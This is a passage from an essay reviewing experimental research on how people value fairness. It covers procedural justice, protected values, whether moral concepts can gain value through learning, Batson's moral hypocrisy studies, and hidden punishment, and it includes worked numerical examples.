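Adults, too, tolerate worse outcomes when they think the procedure was fair, which psychologists call the *fair-process effect*. *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* (Mullen and Bauman, 2026) describes the effect as robust and criticises theories of moral agreement for neglecting it. According to the research it reviews, people consider a procedure fair if it is unbiased, consistent and accurate, if mistakes can be corrected, and if those affected have a say.

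The effect does not by itself show that people value fair procedures for their own sake. A worker who receives six tokens and doesn't know what the others got may reason that an overseer who listens to everyone has probably divided the tokens properly, and so treat the procedure only as evidence about the outcome. Mullen and Bauman report that people do use procedures this way when they can't tell whether an outcome is fair.

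Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) tried to rule out this explanation in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. Students did a scheduling task for which the experimenter set a target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest. Those who spoke afterwards could not have improved the target, but they still rated the procedure as fairer than those who had no say did. Perhaps they appreciated being treated with respect, which was part of the procedure rather than the target.

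People's view of an outcome can also affect their view of the procedure. Mullen and Bauman note that people who trust a decision-maker may start to doubt the procedure after a result they consider immoral. Someone who thinks the coin toss was fair after losing two tokens may therefore want to inspect the coin if the toss sends an innocent person to prison. If people judged procedures entirely separately from outcomes, a shocking verdict would change their opinion of the trial only if it gave them new information about how the court had reached it.

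### The same choice under a different name

In *Do the Right Thing*, Valerio Capraro and David Rand (2018) varied the names of the options but kept the amounts and the procedure the same. In the version of their game that Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara describe, a participant chooses between two payouts for themselves and two others. The equal option gives everyone 13 cents. The efficient option gives one of the others 23 cents and everyone else, including the participant, 13 cents.

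Capraro and Rand asked people to choose between an equal option and an efficient one, which gave the largest total. Some saw the efficient option labelled "be generous" and the equal one "be ungenerous", while others saw the equal option labelled "be fair" and the efficient one "be unfair". Most people thought the favourably labelled option was morally right, and choices tended to shift with the labels. Someone who wants equality, or the largest total, should choose the same option under both sets of labels. People who chose the favourably labelled option were also more generous and cooperative in other games. Capraro and Rand argue that a general wish to do what is right explains much of the behaviour that economists had attributed to a preference for equality or efficiency.

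Without such labels, people disagree about choices like this. Fehr and Schmidt report an experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin in which people chose between 400 for each of two players and 400 for themselves with 750 for the other. The equal option received 31% of the choices. When the question was whether the other player should get 2,000, 62% preferred equality. If many people care about both considerations, a label could easily determine which option they choose.

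Participants could also have inferred from the labels what the experimenter approved of. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara accept this and say that the labels are designed to give such cues. They point out that the labels have a similar effect when choices are private, which makes it less likely that people just want to look good. But people choosing in private can still take "be fair" as a hint about the right answer.

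Participants may still have cared about outcomes. The label "generous" draws attention to the person who could get ten cents more, and "fair" to the one who would be left behind. A participant may care about both and give more weight to whichever the label brings to mind. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that people consult one fixed ranking of distributions. It is weaker evidence that they value the abstract idea of doing right, because the label could have affected their choices by changing which consequences they thought about.

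### Values people refuse to trade

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) used the term *protected values* for values that people say they would not trade for other things, however great the benefit. Someone with a protected value for natural species might say that nobody should cause an extinction, whatever it would achieve.

Baron thinks protected values mainly concern acts. People who hold them often say that the amount of damage makes no difference, as if destroying one species were as wrong as destroying ten. They also tend to see the obligation as personal, meaning that they must not do the destroying themselves. In *Protected Values and Omission Bias* (1999), Ilana Ritov and Baron found that people with protected values were especially reluctant to cause harm by acting, even when doing so would prevent greater harm of the same kind.

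In one standard case, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it would save them but wipe out two other species downstream. Anyone who cares only about how many species survive should open it. Someone with a protected value against causing extinctions may refuse, even though 20 species will then die out instead of two.

People with protected values may still care about consequences. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin (2007) measured preferences in two ways. The first replicated the earlier finding that people with protected values were less sensitive to the numbers. But when the second drew attention to the net benefits of acting, they were more sensitive to the numbers than other people.

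This makes sense if the people who most object to killing off a species also care most about species. When asked whether to open the dam, they think of the extinctions they would cause, and when asked how many species they could save, they think of the fish. Their refusal to open the dam is then good evidence that they attach a negative value to the act, but no evidence that they are indifferent to the outcome.

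It also suggests that some protected values are less absolute than they sound. Suppose a person counts each species lost as −1 and causing extinction as a further −50. They will refuse to open the dam to save 20 species, since −52 is worse than −20, but will open it to save 100. Someone with an absolute prohibition will refuse in both cases. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people often made exceptions after thinking of cases in which the benefits were very large or the harm was small or unlikely. People may say "never" because they have not yet thought of such cases.

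### How much the state would have to contain

Most of these findings are evidence against the view that people care only about final amounts. Not all of them are evidence against the broader view that people value states, because a state can include facts about the past. It is still an open question which past facts a state would have to include to explain the findings.

| Finding | What the state would have to include |
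|---|---|
| People punish a person's greed more than the dice's | Whether a person made the move |
| People refuse 8/2 more often when 5/5 was possible | The options the proposer turned down |
| Children accept inequality from a fair spinner | How someone chose the winner |
| People refuse offers in the impunity game | That they themselves took an unfair share |
| People won't open the dam | Who caused the extinctions |
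| People follow the labels | How they describe the options to themselves |

Whether a person made a move and who caused an extinction are facts about what happened, so they are easy to include in an augmented state. A responder could value "8/2 from dice" at −1 and "8/2 from a greedy proposer" at −6. The options that someone turned down are harder to include because they never happened. Two histories can contain the same events and differ only in whether the proposer could have offered 5/5. The state would therefore need to list what the proposer could have done as well as what the proposer did.

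Beliefs matter too. Fehr and Schmidt describe experiments by Charness and Martin Dufwenberg in which one player could send the other a message before a game of trust. Players who had promised to return a favour were more likely to do so, although the promise was not binding and did not change anyone's payoffs. Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt at letting the other player down. One could instead add "I promised" to the description of the state, but if guilt is the explanation, my choice depends on how much I think you expect from me. Giving you two tokens should make me feel worse if I think you expect five than if I think you expect three.

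Economists have tried to model people's concern for how an outcome came about by giving them preferences over strategies instead of amounts. Uzi Segal and Joel Sobel's version can represent altruism, spite, dislike of inequality and some kinds of reciprocity. Fehr and Schmidt show why it misses other kinds of reciprocity with the example of a man and a woman who would rather spend the evening together, although one prefers boxing and the other ballet. He is being friendly if he goes to the boxing because he expects to find her there, but he is avoiding her if he goes because he expects her to be at the ballet. His choice is the same in both cases, so she can't tell from it whether to be pleased.

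A state that distinguishes these two evenings has to include what he believed about her plans, which she can only guess. The same problem arises with an 8/2 offer. Two responders may see the same offer and the same alternative that the proposer turned down, but if one thinks the proposer is greedy and the other thinks the proposer misread the instructions, only the first has a reason to be angry.

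## Whether a concept can acquire value through learning

The people in these experiments already cared about fairness, greed or extinction. If people value ideas as abstract as justice, they may have learned to, which would require a concept to gain value through experience, as a lever does for a rat. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested this mostly with pictures, cartoon characters and points, and only a few experiments come close to moral ideas.

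### What would count as proof

A girl whose parents praise her whenever she shares her sweets evenly could come to value equal piles of sweets, the act of handing them out, or fairness. As long as she shares only sweets, nobody can tell which she values. The difference appears with something like turns on a swing, which have nothing in common with sweets except that people can share them fairly.

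With a learning rate of 0.5 and praise worth 10, two rounds of praise raise the value a child has stored from 0 to 5 and then to 7.5. Equal turns on the swing then have a value of 7.5 before she has taken a turn if she stored the value on "share fairly", but 0 if she stored it on "split sweets evenly". The value must also affect her choices, because a child can learn to say "fair" approvingly and still refuse to share the swing.

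Passing this test would show only that a concept has learned value. The girl may take equal turns because she expects praise for that too, in which case fairness is a sign of praise to her. If fairness has become rewarding in itself, she should still prefer it when she knows that nobody will praise her again. Her preference should also last, because a habit can outlast its reward for a while, as it did in the sated rat.

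### Fear of animals and fear of tools

People can learn to fear a whole category. Dunsmoor, Martin and LaBar (2011), in *Role of conceptual knowledge in learning and retention of conditioned fear*, showed people 40 pictures of animals and 40 of tools. For some participants, half of the animal pictures came with a shock to the wrist that they had rated as annoying but not painful, and the tool pictures never did. For the others, the categories were swapped. The analysis covers 24 people.

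No picture appeared twice during this training, so learning only about individual pictures would not have helped participants predict shocks. If a shock counts as −1, a value stored for "animal" settles around −0.5, while a value stored for each picture starts at 0 every time. Within the first ten animals and ten tools, participants came to expect more shocks from the dangerous category. They also sweated more when they saw its members. In a surprise memory test the next day, they recognised more pictures from that category, and it made no difference whether a picture had come with a shock.

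Tools have more straight lines than animals, so participants might have learned to fear a shape. Dunsmoor and colleagues tried to prevent this by including mammals, fish, birds and insects, but accept that they cannot rule it out. *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction within a Novel Arbitrary Stimulus* (Vervoort, Vervliet and colleagues, 2014) largely dealt with the problem by using abstract figures. Participants first learned, through a matching task, to group the figures into two categories of four. The experimenters then paired one figure with an unpleasant electrical stimulus, and participants came to fear the other three in its category as well.

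Fear had spread across the category more evenly than it faded. Participants lost their fear of the whole category when the experimenters repeatedly showed the original figure without the stimulus, but they remained afraid of the original when the experimenters did this with one of the other figures. If participants had stored only a single value for the category, it shouldn't have mattered which figure turned out to be safe. They seem to have also stored something about the original figure, or to have treated the safe one as an exception.

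These experiments are good evidence that learned value can spread through a concept, but they measured what people expected and how much they sweated, not what they chose. A better test of choice is what people will give up to avoid a category they have learned to fear. Researchers call this costly safety behaviour, and *The effect of typicality training on costly safety behavior generalization* studies it. Even then, the concept may only be a warning of the shock, since a participant who saw the experimenter unplug the shock machine would probably stop minding the animals.

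### Learning which features matter

Dunsmoor's participants already knew what an animal was, whereas Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, studied how people form a new grouping. Their 33 participants saw cartoon characters like Pac-Man, which differed in colour, stripes and mouth direction, and had to learn which of two fruits each character preferred. Only two of the three features mattered in any block of trials, and participants did not know which.

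Each feature had two versions, so there were 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 characters. Someone who learns about them one at a time has eight cases to learn, but only four if they work out that the mouth is irrelevant. Whatever they learn about a green character with vertical stripes facing left then also applies to the otherwise identical one facing right, even if they have never seen it, which is transfer to a new case on a very small scale.

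Cortese and colleagues fitted models of both kinds of learner to participants' choices. In the first block, most participants learned about the characters one at a time, but by the last block most used the shorter description. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the value participants expected from their choice, and was higher in blocks where they used the shorter description.

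In a second experiment, the researchers tried to add value to a feature directly. They asked 22 of the participants to make a disc grow, and paid them according to its size. The participants did not know that the disc grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for one version of a feature. When the participants returned to the fruit task, they used the shorter description in 123 of 176 blocks (70%) where the rewarded feature mattered, and in 90 of 176 (51%) where it didn't.

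This is unusually strong evidence because the experimenters manipulated the reward instead of measuring a correlation. It fits Sotala's suggestion that people build concepts around what has been rewarding. But it mainly concerns how value helps people form an abstraction, not how an abstraction gains value. The reward may also have made the feature easier to notice without making anyone value it. Cortese and colleagues doubt that attention explains the result, since participants did not know which feature they were being paid for, but a feature can attract attention involuntarily.

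They describe colour and stripes as "one of the lowest levels of abstraction". They think it unlikely that the brain uses an entirely different method for higher levels, though they have not tested this. Justice differs from stripes in at least one important way, because participants could see all three features from the start and only had to ignore one, whereas nobody can tell whether a division is just by ignoring part of what they see.

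### Generosity and money

Generosity is closer to a moral idea, and people often confuse it with wealth. A partner who has 100 points and gives away 20 gives more than one who has 20 and gives away 10, but is less generous. Hackel, Doll and Amodio used this difference in *Instrumental learning of traits versus rewards* (2015) to study what people learn about those who give them things.

Bownds (2015), in *Brain correlates of learning character traits versus rewards*, relays a description of the design. Participants repeatedly chose between partners, who then shared some of their points. Four partners were supposedly people and four were slot machines. The experimenters varied the number of points each partner started with separately from the proportion it gave away, so participants could learn about either.

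In the next phase, participants knew how many points each partner had before choosing, and they preferred partners who had given away a larger proportion. This could still be a preference for money. If both partners in the example now have 40 points, we would expect them to give 8 and 20 based on their records, so even a completely selfish participant should choose the generous one.

When participants then picked a partner for a new cooperative task, they again preferred the generous ones. Across contexts, they relied more on partners' traits than on what they had earned from those partners. Past earnings still had some influence, although a large payout is no sign that someone will be good to work with. *Context-Dependent Learning in Social Interaction* (2022) reported four follow-up experiments in which people hired other players, and likewise concluded that impressions of traits support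 flexible choices.

The learning here carried over to a new situation and affected people's choices, so it passes both parts of the test. But the partner gained value, rather than generosity itself. Participants presumably valued generosity before the experiment, and they learned who was generous. To test whether generosity itself can gain or lose value, an experimenter could have stingy partners bring good results for several weeks, then see whether participants prefer stingy strangers in a task where stinginess doesn't help.

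The finding also seems to depend on how people meet their partners. In a follow-up with voices, *Instrumental learning in social interactions*, participants said they preferred the more generous partners, but generosity had no effect on whom they chose in the test. Past rewards affected their choices but not how much they said they liked a partner. The study suggests that people may have formed their impressions from memories of particular events instead of through reinforcement learning. If so, someone can approve of a trait without having stored a value that guides their choices.

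People may not need many rewards to judge someone's character. *Learning from other minds* argues that models of reward learning underestimate how much people can infer from a single observation. If a hungry man gives away his last sandwich, most people will conclude from that one act that he is generous. They can do this because they have a theory of why he acted, which a running average of rewards does not provide.

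### Goals that become habits

The same goal can require very different actions in different situations. In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), Cushman and Morris tested a version of Cushman's idea that people can store a value for choosing a goal. They proposed that people can select a goal by habit and then plan how to achieve it, which saves effort without making them inflexible.

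*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) gives the example of checking traffic reports before leaving work. Someone may do this every evening out of habit, but still have to think about how to do it if the usual radio station is off the air.

Detecting such a habit requires distinguishing it from both planning and a habit of performing a particular act. Suppose buttons 1 and 2 usually lead to a blue room and button 3 usually leads to a red one. You press 1 to get to the blue room, but an error takes you to a green room, where you find money. A planner learns that the green room is worth visiting and has no new reason to seek the blue one. Someone with a habit attached to the act will be more likely to press 1 again. Someone with a habit attached to the goal will want to reach the blue room more, and so will also be more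 likely to press 2, even though pressing 2 has never brought them anything.

A value attached to a goal therefore extends to actions the person has never taken, as a value attached to a concept should. An overseer who has often been thanked after setting out to "make it even" might adopt the same goal when dividing night shifts, then work out a rota from scratch. But people can pursue a blue room without grouping unlike things together. To "make it even", the overseer must see what even divisions of shifts and tokens have in common, and a habit cannot give the overseer that understanding.

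### Goals that an experimenter makes up

People can also adopt a goal because somebody tells them to. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (2022), McDougle and colleagues had people learn from new images that stood for success. The images substituted for ordinary rewards and produced similar signals in the brain's reward circuits. The earlier version of the study, *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, reports that people's ability to learn this way was related to their performance on a separate test of executive function, the abilities used to hold instructions in mind and control attention.

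If an arbitrary image can come to work as a reward within minutes, it is easier to believe that justice can become a reward too. Schroeder's reward theory of desire seems to imply that the participants briefly wanted a meaningless picture for its own sake. That may be a reason to doubt the theory, since they presumably wanted to do well in the experiment and would have lost interest in the picture as soon as the experiment ended.

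People can also learn from a made-up goal without finding it rewarding. *When 0 is good* (Pan, Molinaro and Collins, 2025) went further and gave people a goal that looked like failure. Participants learned which of three keys to press for each of several images, aiming for "+1" in some blocks and "+0" in others. The analysis covers 90 people.

| Images to learn | Correct when the goal was +1 | Correct when the goal was +0 |
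|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 83% |
| 6 | 75% | 71% |

Guessing would have given 33%, so people learned well in both conditions. They did slightly less well when they had to treat zero as good, but the gap narrowed with practice. A model that combined working memory (what people can keep in mind for a short time) with a simple habit that strengthens the tendency to repeat whatever they have just done explained their choices better than a model in which people learn from reward.

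Suppose someone presses the wrong key for an image, and the stored strength of that choice is 0.33. A reward learner with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers it to 0.33 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.33) ≈ 0.30. In Pan and colleagues' model, the habit updates as if every outcome were 1, although its learning rate may be lower after failures. With a rate of 0.05, the same error raises the strength to 0.33 + 0.05 × (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.36. A person with this habit will sometimes repeat an error because they have made it before, and participants who had six images to learn tended to do this.

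A person can pursue a goal successfully by remembering it and repeating what they usually do, without the goal ever becoming a reward. The same could be true of someone who keeps to a standard of justice. An overseer might remember that the company wants equal shares and, after a few years, hand them out without thinking.

### Why brain activity is not enough

Activity in the brain's reward areas may not show that a concept has acquired value. The neuroscientist John O'Doherty has warned that many signals that look like value could instead reflect attention, the identity of an outcome or the body's preparation to act. They could also reflect *salience*, which is how much something stands out or matters, whether it is good or bad.

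Suppose a brain area responds more to a prize of ten dollars than to a prize of one. It could be tracking value or salience, since the larger prize is both better and more striking. Testing the response to a loss of ten dollars distinguishes these explanations, because the loss has a much lower value than either prize but is about as salient as the larger one.

O'Doherty reviews several manipulations that help to identify value. An experimenter can compare gains with losses, or let people eat their fill, as in the devaluation test on rats. A value signal for the food should then fall, while a signal for its appearance should not. The value signal should also be stronger in people who like a particular snack than in people who don't. No single test rules out every alternative explanation, because people may look longer at whatever they like.

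If justice has acquired value, people should respond more strongly to a just verdict than to an unjust one, even though the unjust one may hold their attention better. Their response should also drop if they learn that the judge took a bribe to reach the verdict they admired, although the sentence is the same.

*Semantic structures facilitate threat memory integration throughout the medial temporal lobe* (Cooper, Hennings and colleagues, 2024) shows how much brain activity and behaviour can differ. Participants first saw pictures of animals with one shape, such as a circle, and pictures of tools with another, such as a square. The experimenters then gave them shocks with the circle alone and tested whether they would react to new animals, which had never been paired with a shock.

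In the first test afterwards, new animals produced more activity than new tools in parts of the amygdala and hippocampus, two regions deep in the brain important for fear and memory. Changes in how the brain represented the category lasted more than 24 hours in some areas. People also remembered the earlier animal pictures better. Yet on average they did not sweat more or expect more shocks when they saw new animals, and in two of the four tests they expected slightly fewer shocks. Those who thought the animals more typical of their category did sweat more in the first test, but the evidence for this was weak.

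Experience had evidently changed how participants represented the category of animals. But it probably would not have affected whether they chose to pet a dog or hold a hammer, even though someone looking only at the amygdala might conclude that they had learned to fear animals.

Activity in brain areas linked to value can also reflect a person's current goal. Pan and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Romy Frömer and others in which these areas responded strongly to outcomes that fitted the participants' goal, even when those outcomes conflicted with what the participants found rewarding. A juror told to look for evidence of guilt might respond this way to a bloodstained glove without valuing bloodstains.

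### Honour and values that people will not sell

Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues reported in 2011 that abstract words tend to have more emotional content than concrete ones, and that this helps explain why people recognise them slightly faster when the words are alike in other respects. Perhaps people learn what abstract words mean partly through the feelings that go with them. These findings give some support to the claim that people can like or dislike a concept, but recognising the word "justice" quickly is little evidence that someone would give up tokens for justice.

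In 2007, Roland Zahn and colleagues studied moral and social ideas more directly by asking people in a scanner to judge whether words such as "honor" and "brave" were related in meaning. These words produced more activity in the upper front part of the temporal lobes than words about animal functions did. The activity did not depend on whether the social concept was good or bad, so by O'Doherty's standards it looks more like a signal of meaning than of value.

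In 2009, Zahn and colleagues had people imagine acting in line with a social value such as generosity, or against it. Activity in the same part of the temporal lobes again reflected how detailed the concept was, while feelings such as guilt and pride were related to activity in other brain regions. This suggests that knowing what generosity is and feeling something about a generous act are partly separate, so someone could understand justice very well and still be unmoved by it.

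In a 2012 study that Haas cites, Gregory Berns and colleagues offered people real money to give up statements of their personal values, and treated the ones people refused to sell as sacred. These values were associated with more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, two brain areas that earlier studies had linked to retrieving rules. Berns and colleagues concluded that people handle sacred values by applying rules rather than weighing costs and benefits.

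Refusing real money is better evidence that people care about a value than a brain scan is. The inference from active brain areas to the use of rules is weaker because, as May and colleagues point out, a brain region can have many functions. The study also began with values that people already had, so it cannot show whether they learned them from rewards, arguments or their parents' example.

Models of moral choice do not fill this gap. *Neurocomputational mechanisms engaged in moral choices and moral learning* (Qu, Bénistant and Dreher, 2022) reviews models that put a weight on features such as inequality, harm or dishonesty. In one experiment, people could accept money for themselves or for a charity, but only if some money also went to a bad cause, and the model estimated how much weight they gave to benefiting the bad cause. Qu and colleagues suggest that people first represent a choice,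 including the moral principles at stake, then value the options, and that learning can later change both steps.

A person could learn to value a principle in this way. But the researchers choose the model's features, and someone who has never thought about fairness could still respond to the difference between two payoffs.

### An experiment on a new standard of justice

Different experiments each provide part of the evidence that a concept can acquire value through learning, but none provides all of it. In the fear experiments, fear spread to animals that people had never seen, but nobody had to choose anything. In the generosity experiments, people chose generous partners for a new task, but they did not have to learn that generosity was good. Moral learning carried over furthest in the experiments on decision strategies, where people applied what they had learned to a real donation. However,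 they had learned which decision strategy to trust, not to care about an idea such as justice.

Adults already care about justice, so researchers cannot observe them starting to care about it. They could instead teach adults an unfamiliar standard for dividing things. Participants could learn two, "whoever waited longest gets the most" and "whoever travelled furthest gets the most", and practise until they can apply both correctly to new cases. They would then divide tokens between workers. Half the participants would earn money and praise for following the waiting standard, and the other half for following the travelling standard.

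The experimenters would have to make sure that participants could not do well from the numbers alone, for example by learning to like 8/2 splits. An 8/2 split should be right as often as it is wrong, depending on who waited longest. The waiting worker should appear on the left as often as on the right, and travellers should be as pleasant as people who waited.

In the test itself, participants would assign night shifts, seats or the blame for a broken machine. These have little in common with tokens except that the same standards apply. A larger share of night shifts or blame is worse, so for those participants would have to reverse what they did with tokens. The experimenters would then announce that payments and praise had ended, and let people choose in secret.

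| What the participant has learned | New goods, payment still possible | First secret choices after payment ends | After many secret choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| To like certain splits of tokens | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| That the standard brings payment | Follows the standard | Stops | Does not follow it |
| A habit of following the standard | Follows the standard | Follows it | Gradually stops |
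| To find the standard rewarding in itself | Follows the standard | Follows it | Still follows it |

Participants should have to pay to follow the standard, because otherwise they might follow it out of boredom. If someone will pay up to 30 cents to give the better shift to the worker who waited longer, but only 2 cents a month later, the value has mostly faded. The experimenters could also reveal that a clerk had mixed up the waiting times. A participant who values the standard should immediately want to correct the rota, while one who has only grown fond of a particular worker should not.

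Brain scans could add evidence, because the same division would follow the trained standard for one group and break it for the other. A value signal should be higher in the group that learned to approve of the division. If the signal were equally high in both groups, it might just reflect that the division was surprising or hard to judge.

Even a clear success would have two possible explanations. Participants might have come to value the waiting standard because it brought rewards. Or they might have taken the rewards as evidence that justice requires this standard in the workshop, and valued it because they already cared about justice. The experimenters could make the second explanation less likely by using a standard that seems unrelated to justice, such as giving the most to whoever comes first in the alphabet. But the more arbitrary the standard, the less they would learn about moral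 ideas.

Researchers who chose young children as participants, because their ideas of fairness are still forming, would have to begin well before age six. Shaw and Olson's six-year-olds already threw away erasers to avoid favouring anyone, and much younger children may not yet understand the standards. It would also be unethical to spend years rewarding some children for sharing and others for taking sides. Researchers could follow families in which parents already praise different things, but parents who praise fairness probably differ from other parents in many other ways, which may also affect their children.

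## Whether people want justice itself

An overseer who stays late to correct a worker's pay, with nobody there to thank them, may want justice for the worker, or may want to keep thinking of themselves as fair. People can act on either motive when nobody is watching, so an experimenter cannot separate the two just by letting people choose in private.

### What a fair act is for

In *Four Motives for Community Involvement*, the psychologists Batson, Ahmad and Tsang (2002) distinguish four motives by their ultimate goals. Egoism aims at one's own welfare, altruism at the welfare of other individuals, and collectivism at the welfare of a group. *Principlism* aims to uphold a moral principle, such as justice.

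Egoism in this sense is much broader than greed and includes acting fairly to win praise, avoid guilt or see oneself as a good person. Whether people want fairness for itself or for these benefits matters because they drop an instrumental goal when they find an easier way to get what they really want. Batson and colleagues give the example of a business executive who supports a new bicycle path to improve their public image. The executive will probably lose interest in the path if a less expensive way to look good comes along.

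Suppose an overseer gives up three tokens by splitting fairly, and values a reputation for fairness at five tokens. Splitting fairly brings 5 − 3 = 2, while announcing a fair split and secretly keeping the tokens brings 5, so an overseer who wants only the reputation will cheat. An overseer who values fairness itself at five, and doesn't care about reputation, will split fairly, because the announcement alone gives them nothing they want.

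Many people evidently give so as not to disappoint someone or look selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* describes a version of the dictator game run by Jason Dana and others, in which one player decides how much of $10 to give a stranger, who cannot refuse. After deciding, players could instead take $9 and leave, and the stranger would get nothing and never hear about the game. Of 40 players, 11 left, including nine who had planned to give something. In a second study, 43% left. But when the stranger would never know there had been a choice, whether the player stayed or left, only 4% left, 54% stayed and gave nothing, and about 42% gave something.

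### A good task and a dull one

Batson's best-known experiments test whether people will settle for seeing themselves as fair instead of being fair. Each participant privately assigned one task to themselves and the other to another person, who would think chance had decided. One task earned raffle tickets for a $30 prize. The other earned nothing, and the experimenters described it as rather dull.

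In the first study in *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), 16 of 20 participants gave themselves the good task, though only one of them said this was moral. The experimenters then told new participants that most people thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance at the good task, and supplied a coin. In later versions, the experimenters labelled the sides of the coin or put a mirror in front of the participant.

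| Situation | Participants who took the good task |
|---|---|
| No mention of fairness | 80% |
| Coin available, did not flip it | 90% |
| Coin available, flipped it | 90% |
| Labelled coin, flipped it | 86% |
| Mirror turned away, flipped an unlabelled coin | 85% |
| Facing a mirror, flipped an unlabelled coin | 50% |
| Facing a mirror, did not flip | 62% |

In the first coin experiment, nine of the ten people who flipped got the good task. A result that favourable to the flippers would happen with a fair coin only about 1% of the time. With the labelled coin, 24 of 28 got the good task, which would happen by chance about once in 11,000 times. Around 14 of those 28 should have lost the toss, but only four gave the good task away, so roughly ten must have ignored the coin or flipped it again.

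In the first coin experiment, people who flipped the coin rated the morality of their choice at 7.3 out of 9 on average, and people who didn't flip rated theirs at 4.0. People who won the flip fairly could have raised the flippers' average, so in a later study the experimenters secretly watched the coin. Fair winners rated themselves at 7.5. People who lost and took the good task anyway, or kept flipping until they won, rated themselves at 5.6, still well above the 3.9 average for people who took it without flipping.

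Batson uses the term *moral hypocrisy* for the motive to appear moral, even to oneself, while avoiding the sacrifice of being moral. This requires some self-deception, and Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two ways people might manage it. They might misperceive what they did, for example by staying vague about which side of the coin meant what, or they might avoid comparing what they did with their standards. Labelling the coin made misperception difficult but changed little. The mirror, which makes people more aware of themselves, should make the comparison harder to avoid, and in front of it the coin's results looked fair. But only 23 people flipped the coin in the two mirror conditions together, so the 50% is a rough figure.

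### Hypocrisy or a weak principle

Someone who flips a coin to decide who gets a dull task, then overrules the result, may not have planned to cheat. Suppose they value fairness at 2 and avoiding the task at 3. Before the toss, agreeing to a fair coin means an expected loss of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is less than the value they place on fairness. Once they lose the toss, being fair means a certain loss of 3, which is more. Batson and Thompson call this *overpowered integrity* in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* (2001), and report evidence of both integrity and hypocrisy.

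The evidence for integrity comes from letting participants choose who flips the coin. Someone who means to cheat should want to flip it themselves, but 80% of those who used the coin asked the experimenter to flip it. They gave up the chance to cheat before they knew the result, as a person who wants a fair procedure would. But participants seem to have given up this principle easily. When the other task gave uncomfortable electric shocks for wrong answers, only 25% let the experimenter flip. Half took the good task without using the coin, and readily admitted that this was not right.

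Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy*, found less integrity than Batson did. In their studies, with 256 participants in all, people let a seemingly fair coin determine payoffs only if they could fudge the result. The 80% figure may therefore not hold outside Batson's set-up.

In *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue*, Joshua May (2017) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the cheating. May asks why participants who believed that nobody would find out bothered to fiddle with the coin when they could simply have taken the good task. People need to justify themselves in private, May argues, only if they care about acting justifiably. Batson counts avoiding guilt as egoistic. May replies that someone who didn't care about morality might fear punishment but would have nothing to feel guilty about.

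This reply is strong against the claim that people care only about what others think, but weaker against the possibility that guilt is a leftover from childhood. A boy whose parents scolded him for every unfair act may feel bad about unfairness for the rest of his life, through the same learning that gave the overseer a low value for 8/2 splits. If fiddling with the coin relieved this feeling, he would have a reason to do it even if he didn't want the other person to have a fair chance.

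In *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, Maureen Sie (2015) doubts that taking the good task is wrong. Sie imagines someone who kneels to help a stranger pick up dropped groceries and sees an expensive-looking bracelet. Another helper who sees it at the same moment has an equal claim to it, but if that helper is still on the way, the first one is just lucky. Batson's participants never met the other person and may reasonably have felt lucky too, until the experimenters mentioned equal chances. When participants faced the mirror without hearing about any standard, four said that taking the good task was the most moral choice. Batson suspects that they picked a standard to suit themselves, but Sie thinks people can be honestly unsure which principle applies.

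A field experiment by Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer is consistent with Sie's doubt. At a bus stop in Las Vegas, a man in a hurry gave a stranger $20 in casino chips and said the stranger could split them with another man standing nearby. Every stranger tested kept all the chips. This is evidence that they don't want fairness only if they saw keeping the chips as unfair.

People also become fairer when they imagine themselves in the other person's place. In another of Batson's experiments, participants started with two raffle tickets for each correct answer, while the other person got none. Only 38% changed this to one each, compared with 83% of those who first imagined themselves in the other's place. The increase may have come from sympathy for the other person, which Batson classifies as altruism, rather than from a desire for justice itself.

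### Punishment that the offender never notices

In Batson's experiments, people can gain by cheating but must give up something good to be fair. In punishment experiments, by contrast, people keep their money if they do nothing about an injustice. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, asked whether people would pay to punish someone who would never find out about the punishment.

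The 111 men in the punisher's role each played 54 games, with different partners every time. In each game, the punisher and a bystander could each entrust five Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money by a number from two to six, and the trustee could return half of it, a quarter or nothing. The punisher then received another five francs and could spend them to reduce the trustee's earnings, which fell by two francs for every franc spent.

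In the open condition, the trustee got a message about the punishment. In the hidden condition, the trustee got no message and could not infer the punishment from the final sum, because many combinations of multipliers, returns and punishments led to the same sum. The punishers had to pass a quiz to show that they understood this. In other games, a computer decided how much the trustee returned.

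| If the punisher wants | Open punishment of unfair trustees | Hidden punishment of unfair trustees | Punishment when a computer decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| To deter the trustee | More than for fair trustees | No more than for fair trustees | No more than for fair returns |
| Retribution | More than for fair trustees | More than for fair trustees | No more than for fair returns |
| More equal earnings, or to hurt anyone who is ahead | More than for fair trustees | More than for fair trustees | More than for fair returns |

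Even in the hidden condition, people punished unfair trustees more than fair ones, whether they or the bystander had been the victim. They also punished trustees who had chosen to return nothing more than trustees for whom a computer had made the same choice, so a dislike of unequal earnings cannot explain all of the punishment. People punished more often and more heavily when the punishment was open than when it was hidden. Crockett and colleagues conclude that people value retribution apart from any deterrent effect.

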